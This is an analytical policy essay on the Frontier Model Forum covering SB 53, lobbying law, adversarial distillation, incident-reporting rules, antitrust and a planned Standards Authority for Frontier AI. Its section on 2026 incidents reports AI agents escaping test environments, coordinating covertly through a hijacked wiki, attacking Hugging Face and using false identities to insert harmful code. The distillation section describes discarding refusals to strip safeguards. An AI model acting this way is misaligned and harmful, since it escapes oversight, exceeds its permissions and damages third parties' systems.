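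SB 53 has more force than anything the Forum has published, since the Forum's reports are only guidance. The law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. But it lets each company define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the members' differing thresholds for biological weapons could all remain in place. A company that set a lax threshold could comply with the law by keeping to that threshold.

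These terms suit the Forum's members. They had already written frameworks before SB 53 passed, so compliance costs them less than it would cost a large competitor without one. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want a law that codifies their existing practice and makes competitors match it. Stigler's classic story fits less well, because the duty to publish a framework applies only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which exempts small companies. If the thresholds are too lax, the public bears the risk of an accident or attack that stricter rules might have prevented.

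Europe's AI Act reaches further, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. By June 2025, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Rijo cites, 12 developers had released models at or above that level, at least six of them outside the Forum. Companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that the code, drafted with industry participation, grew weaker with each draft until protections for human rights became optional. The code is a more plausible case of regulatory capture than SB 53, because critics can point to specific protections that the drafters weakened. But their complaint concerns the industry as a whole and does not establish that the Forum had any part in weakening the code.

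Whether SB 53 meets the first condition for capture depends on what it is compared with. It protects the public better than voluntary promises do, but less than a law with independently set thresholds might. A critic would need to show that such a law could have passed and that the companies prevented it. The evidence about the Forum is even further from proving the second condition.

Defenders also have a good reason for involving the companies. Mark Fagan, a lecturer in public policy at Harvard, told Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, that developers will always know more than regulators about how their systems work. Fagan expected lawmakers to use the Forum, but cautiously, and held policymakers responsible for preventing undue influence. That is fair if officials can independently check what they hear. The former congressional staffer compared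 debating technical details with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, funded from outside industry.

Voluntary safety work can also affect how strict people think the law should be. Some commenters on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued that AI companies were more cooperative than tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had been, citing the AI companies' safety reports and scaling frameworks. The comparison may be accurate, but it also shows that a company can benefit from a framework in a debate about regulation before anyone has established how well it works.

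### Adversarial distillation

In February 2026 the Forum published a brief on adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs without permission. The members have an unusually direct commercial interest in this issue.

To distil a model, a company sends it many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The company's model can gain some of the original's abilities for much less than the original developer spent. It may lack the original's safeguards, because the company can discard every answer in which the original refused a dangerous request and train only on the rest. If the company then releases its model for anyone to download, the original developer cannot monitor users or withdraw access.

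When other companies copy the outputs of members' models, they also threaten the members' income. Members spend heavily to build better models, and a cheap imitation can take their customers. A critic may note that the Forum has published a brief on this copying, but none on its members' use of writers' and artists' work to train their models.

The danger can be real even if the Forum's members profit from preventing it. Counterfeit medicines, for example, lose drug companies money and can also kill people. Likewise, if a model can help someone develop a biological weapon, a copy of that ability without safeguards is dangerous. A brief is also not enough to show regulatory capture, because it is not public policy and a policy based on it might benefit the public.

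If the copying company added safeguards as strong as the original's, most of the safety concern would disappear, but the commercial concern would remain. The same would be true if the company copied only a harmless skill, such as writing advertisements. Measures aimed at dangerous abilities, such as sharing signs that someone is extracting answers about biological weapons, are easy to defend on safety grounds, but a general ban on learning from a rival's outputs would mostly protect the market position of the leading companies.

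The distinction will matter more if the members seek help from governments. As *Beyond Training* points out, an industry body cannot compel outsiders, and a company that distils a member's model without permission is likely to be an outsider. Members can block suspicious accounts and warn each other, but only a government can impose penalties on a company that ignores them. If members asked for penalties regardless of how well the copying company protected its model, safety alone would not explain the request.

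## Does the Forum lobby, and does it constrain its members?

The Forum says it does not lobby. A critic can reply that company policy staff oversee it, that it advises Congress and the White House, and that this is lobbying whatever the Forum calls it. The two sides partly mean different things by "lobbying".

### What counts as lobbying

Mark Fagan, the Harvard lecturer who expected lawmakers to use the Forum cautiously, told Confino that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. He assumes that people who visit policymakers come to promote a position for their supporters, not out of altruism. For a corporation, those supporters are its shareholders.

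US disclosure law is much narrower. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act* page gives the legal definitions. A "lobbying contact" is a communication with certain federal officials, on a client's behalf, about legislation, rules or other government policy. The officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President, White House staff, and mostly senior or politically appointed people elsewhere in the executive branch. The law then exempts many communications, including most of what the Forum does in public:

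| Communication | Broad sense | Federal disclosure law |
|---|---|---|
| Meserole testifies to a House subcommittee | Lobbying, if he recommends a policy | Exempt |
| The Forum answers a published request for comments | Lobbying, if it recommends a policy | Exempt |
| The Forum publishes a brief on how to write reporting rules | Lobbying | Exempt |
| A Forum employee privately urges a congressional aide to support a bill | Lobbying | Lobbying contact |
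| A Forum specialist discusses test methods with a career government scientist | Possibly lobbying | Usually not a contact, because the law does not cover the scientist |

An exempt communication can still count towards an organisation's lobbying activity if it supports a lobbying contact. For example, if Meserole used his testimony to prepare for a private call asking a representative to back a bill, his work on the testimony would count.

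An organisation that makes lobbying contacts may not have to register. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), employees count as lobbyists only if they make more than one contact and spend at least 20% of their time on lobbying over three months. Someone who works 40 hours a week could lobby for about 100 hours a quarter without reaching that threshold. An organisation with its own lobbyists has to register only if it also expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.

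The Forum reported no more than $2,000 of lobbying costs for its first year, in the tax return that Siviq republishes. Tax law defines lobbying somewhat differently from the federal registration rules, but this amount is so far below the registration threshold that the Forum almost certainly did not have to register that year. An organisation can therefore do a little lobbying without appearing in the federal lobbying register.

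### What the Forum has asked for

The Frontier Model Forum lists five public comments and one appearance before Congress. Four of the comments went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or its AI centre. They concern technical subjects: managing the misuse of models, chemical and biological risks, a standard for testing AI, and the security of AI agents.

The fifth comment is the most political. In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public, including industry groups, which priority actions belonged in the government's planned AI Action Plan, in a notice published by the Federal Register (2025). In its response, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked the government to:

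- keep investing in the science of measuring AI capabilities, methods of managing risk and specialist expertise;
- lead the development of international AI standards and work more closely with foreign testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute;
- continue national security testing, including new test facilities and programmes of voluntary evaluation before and after models are released.

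Most of the response consists of policy requests, so it is lobbying in Fagan's sense. It also contains some technical information, for example that the science of evaluation is immature and that the government knows things about weapons that companies do not.

The requests are mild, and all of them could benefit the public. They would also help the Forum's members, who would gain from publicly funded research on testing and would spend less following one international standard than many national ones. Most importantly, the Forum asked for voluntary government evaluations, which its members could decline, although it did not argue against compulsory ones.

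When the White House invited industry groups to name their priorities, the Forum requested nothing on overriding state AI laws, limiting liability for harm, or copyright, three subjects that could be worth far more to its members. An ordinary trade association would have had strong reasons to raise them, so their absence is good evidence that the Forum's policy against lobbying has some effect.

However, the policy barely restricts its members, because they can lobby for themselves. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that AI companies could point to an order by President Trump as evidence of their growing influence. It would be unfair to count that lobbying as the Forum's, but a member's lobbyist can cite a Forum brief as the industry's technical consensus, and the member's director on the Forum's board may work in the same policy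 department as the lobbyist. Under the disclosure law, the research behind the brief would count as lobbying activity only if it was intended for use in lobbying at the time it was done, and the Forum's published documents show no such intention.

### The June 2026 testimony

Meserole told the House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that, in line with the Forum's policy against lobbying, he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" and aim to inform the debate instead. Much of his testimony fits that description. He reported how well recent models did on hacking tests, gave examples of criminals and foreign governments using AI, and explained how defenders could use the same abilities. He did not ask the subcommittee to pass or reject any bill.

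But he also recommended that policymakers strengthen existing channels for sharing information "rather than creating entirely new channels". He wanted clear guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the government might have to publish sensitive information that companies give it voluntarily. He thought guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable.

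Meserole, who heads the Forum, favours building on existing channels because it is faster. That is a sensible reason, but Congress could instead create the independent clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. Meserole is therefore arguing for one policy over another, and the one he prefers benefits the Forum, which runs one of the existing channels.

Meserole made a stronger claim when he said that any effort to secure critical infrastructure "will be ineffective" without a parallel effort against distillation. That is an overstatement, because a water company that fixes the flaws in its software is safer against many attackers even if a foreign developer has copied an American model. Distillation could give more people access to powerful tools, as he argued, but it is also the security problem in which the Forum's members have the clearest commercial interest.

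The request for legal guidance is easier to defend. If companies do not know whether they can legally warn a rival, their lawyers may tell them to keep quiet, and the public loses the benefit of the warning.

The Forum's statement that it does not lobby is reasonable if it means that the Forum does not campaign for or against bills, but misleading if readers take it to mean that the Forum does not try to influence policy. It does, though modestly and in documents that its critics can read and answer. Its private conversations with officials are harder to judge, because the disclosure law would reveal them only if they were frequent and expensive enough to require registration.

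### Advice on incident rules

The Forum has also offered advice on rules that would bind its own members. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that it thinks policymakers often confuse. Suppose a company finds that its AI agents can get out of a test environment:

- If it warns other developers so that they can check their own environments, that is information sharing. It is continuous, goes in several directions and aims to prevent harm.
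- If the agents break into another company's computers and the developer formally notifies a government authority, that is incident reporting. A specific event triggers it, and it lets the authority see what is happening.
- If staff shut the agents down, repair the damage and find out what went wrong, that is incident response. It happens in real time, and the affected company usually leads it.

The distinction is useful. The Forum points out, for example, that a law requiring reports does not give anyone the staff or procedures to act on them.

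In the brief, the Forum also recommends that governments write reporting rules with precise definitions, tied to concrete thresholds or types of harm, and that the companies that must report help develop them. It warns that broad definitions would bury serious incidents under trivial ones. It also wants deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. A law can allow that time without a long delay if it requires a short notice first and a full account later. The European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires an early warning within 24 hours, then a fuller notification, and a final report about a month after that notification.

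The Forum would generally leave near misses to voluntary channels, on the grounds that companies will be more candid there. But a near miss may be the best warning a regulator could get, and under this approach the company decides who hears about it.

### Can the Forum make its members do anything?

In describing its governance, the Frontier Model Forum mentions no power to inspect a member's models, order a safety measure, delay a release, impose a fine or expel a company. Any such action would also need the support of a board on which the companies sit. The Forum did confirm on its first tax return that it regularly monitors and enforces compliance with its policy on directors' conflicts of interest.

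The information-sharing agreement may be a partial exception. It limits what a member can do with information from a rival, and a company that broke those limits might face a legal claim. That would protect the company that shared the information, but it would not oblige any member to share information or to make its models safer.

The Forum's guidance could gain force if others adopt it. Meserole told the subcommittee that the Forum helps develop formal standards, and he cited a project at INCITS, a US standards organisation, to write one for managing frontier AI risks. Customers can write a formal standard into contracts, auditors can check companies against it, and California's SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they incorporate such standards. In each case, though, someone other than the Forum would have the power to enforce the standard.

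### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested whether voluntary arrangements were enough. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes three in which AI agents left their test environments and took unauthorised actions. In the best known, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, in July. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had worked out how to communicate, and that about 700 worked together on the attack.

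In another incident, OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki by late May and were using it as a message board. This became public only in September, although OpenAI had apparently known about it for months. In the third, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an agent used false identities to try to get harmful code into a public software project.

The Forum's channel exists for events like these. The agreement covers dangerous capabilities, including the ability to act autonomously. If OpenAI knew about the wiki before July and told the other members, those members could have checked whether their own agents were communicating the same way.

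The public evidence does not establish whether OpenAI warned other Forum members. Moody does not mention the Forum, and the Forum published its two accounts of the channel's work in February and May, before the attack on Hugging Face. Because the exchanges are confidential, outsiders would probably hear nothing whether the channel had worked well or not at all, so it would be wrong to conclude that it failed. But the Forum cannot expect credit for a warning that no outsider can confirm. It could settle the matter by stating whether members received one, without revealing technical details.

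The incidents are clearer evidence about whether the Forum can constrain its members. Membership did not prevent OpenAI from running tests that its own agents escaped, and it did not lead to prompt public disclosure of the wiki incident. The Forum had no announced power to block such tests or require disclosure.

### Antitrust law

A stronger Forum would face a legal problem, because US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by their effects on competition.

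Telling a rival about a jailbreak carries little antitrust risk, since it does not affect what either company charges or sells. Sharing prices or release dates would be much riskier. An agreement that no member will release a model until it passes a shared test falls somewhere in between, because it might prevent a disaster but would also commit rivals to holding back products.

A good motive may not be enough to justify an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price when seeking work. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The court held that this argument was not a valid defence.

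Uncertainty about the law can also discourage agreements that would be legal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety testing, information sharing and resource pooling, even where these are demonstrably beneficial. He looks for ways to allow such cooperation without abandoning the basic principles of competition policy. Companies can also use antitrust as an excuse to avoid commitments they dislike, and clearer guidance would make that harder.

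On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. Within a week, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that such statements amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The case concerns statements about slowing AI, not the Forum's exchanges about jailbreaks and threats. Plaintiffs in such cases must show that the companies reached an agreement, since rivals can express the same opinion independently. Even so, the suit may make company lawyers more cautious about any joint commitment.

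### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's founders are now planning a separate body that might have more power. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Amodei's public call for a slowdown.

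Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's provisional name and proposed tasks.

The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under the oversight of a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most firms that trade securities for the public must belong to FINRA, so a firm that it expels can lose its business.

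| | The Forum | Standards Authority, as reported | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Publish guidance, support research and run an information-sharing channel | Set standards for testing before release and for reporting incidents; certify outside auditors | Write rules for brokerage firms and examine whether they comply |
| Penalties | None announced | Not set out | Fines, suspension and expulsion |
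| Government oversight | None | None planned | SEC |

Without government backing, the Standards Authority would be easier to ignore than FINRA, because an AI company could refuse to join or could leave when a decision went against it. Courts have also protected some of the conduct of securities self-regulators from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises them. A private body set up by three leading AI companies could not count on the same protection if it tried to stop a release.

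The companies first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. This counts against the view that they were simply trying to avoid supervision, but it does not address critics' concerns about how they would use official authority if they got it. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them. Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, have also criticised industry self-regulation.

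Testing costs illustrate Gomez's concern. If the authority required a $10 million evaluation for every major release, OpenAI could easily pay, while a smaller company might release fewer models or none. A fair body would need to give smaller developers a say in the rules and match the cost of testing to the danger of the model.

It is unclear how the authority would relate to the Forum. One interpretation is that the Forum was too weak. It already had staff, working groups and legal arrangements, but after three years it still lacked the power to set standards for incident reporting or to certify auditors. When its founders wanted both, three of them started planning another organisation.

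The Forum may also have helped prepare for the new authority. It had brought the companies' specialists together, and its reports on testing, thresholds and outside assessors cover much of what the authority would need to standardise. A good reason to keep the two separate is that companies may hide mistakes from a body that can punish them. In US aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of near misses, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. The Forum could similarly keep its confidential channel while the authority sets and checks standards.

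Both interpretations can be true, since an organisation can do useful preparatory work and still be too weak for the next step. The case that the Forum served as preparation will be much stronger if the authority adopts the Forum's methods and adds independent checks. If the authority issues more voluntary guidance instead, it will share the Forum's main weakness.

The White House has also chosen a voluntary approach. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump published an accord signed by four Forum members and two other companies. The accord appears to be the same agreement as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes as a four-point plan for independent audits and strong internal controls. "Morally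 binding" means a company that breaks its word faces criticism but no legal penalty. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

The Standards Authority could decide whether an auditor is competent and independent, since certifying auditors is among its proposed tasks. But it may not open until early 2027. The companies signed the accord in September, and in December they accepted a deadline under it of the end of 2026 for hiring external auditors. They may therefore choose their auditors before the authority has certified any.
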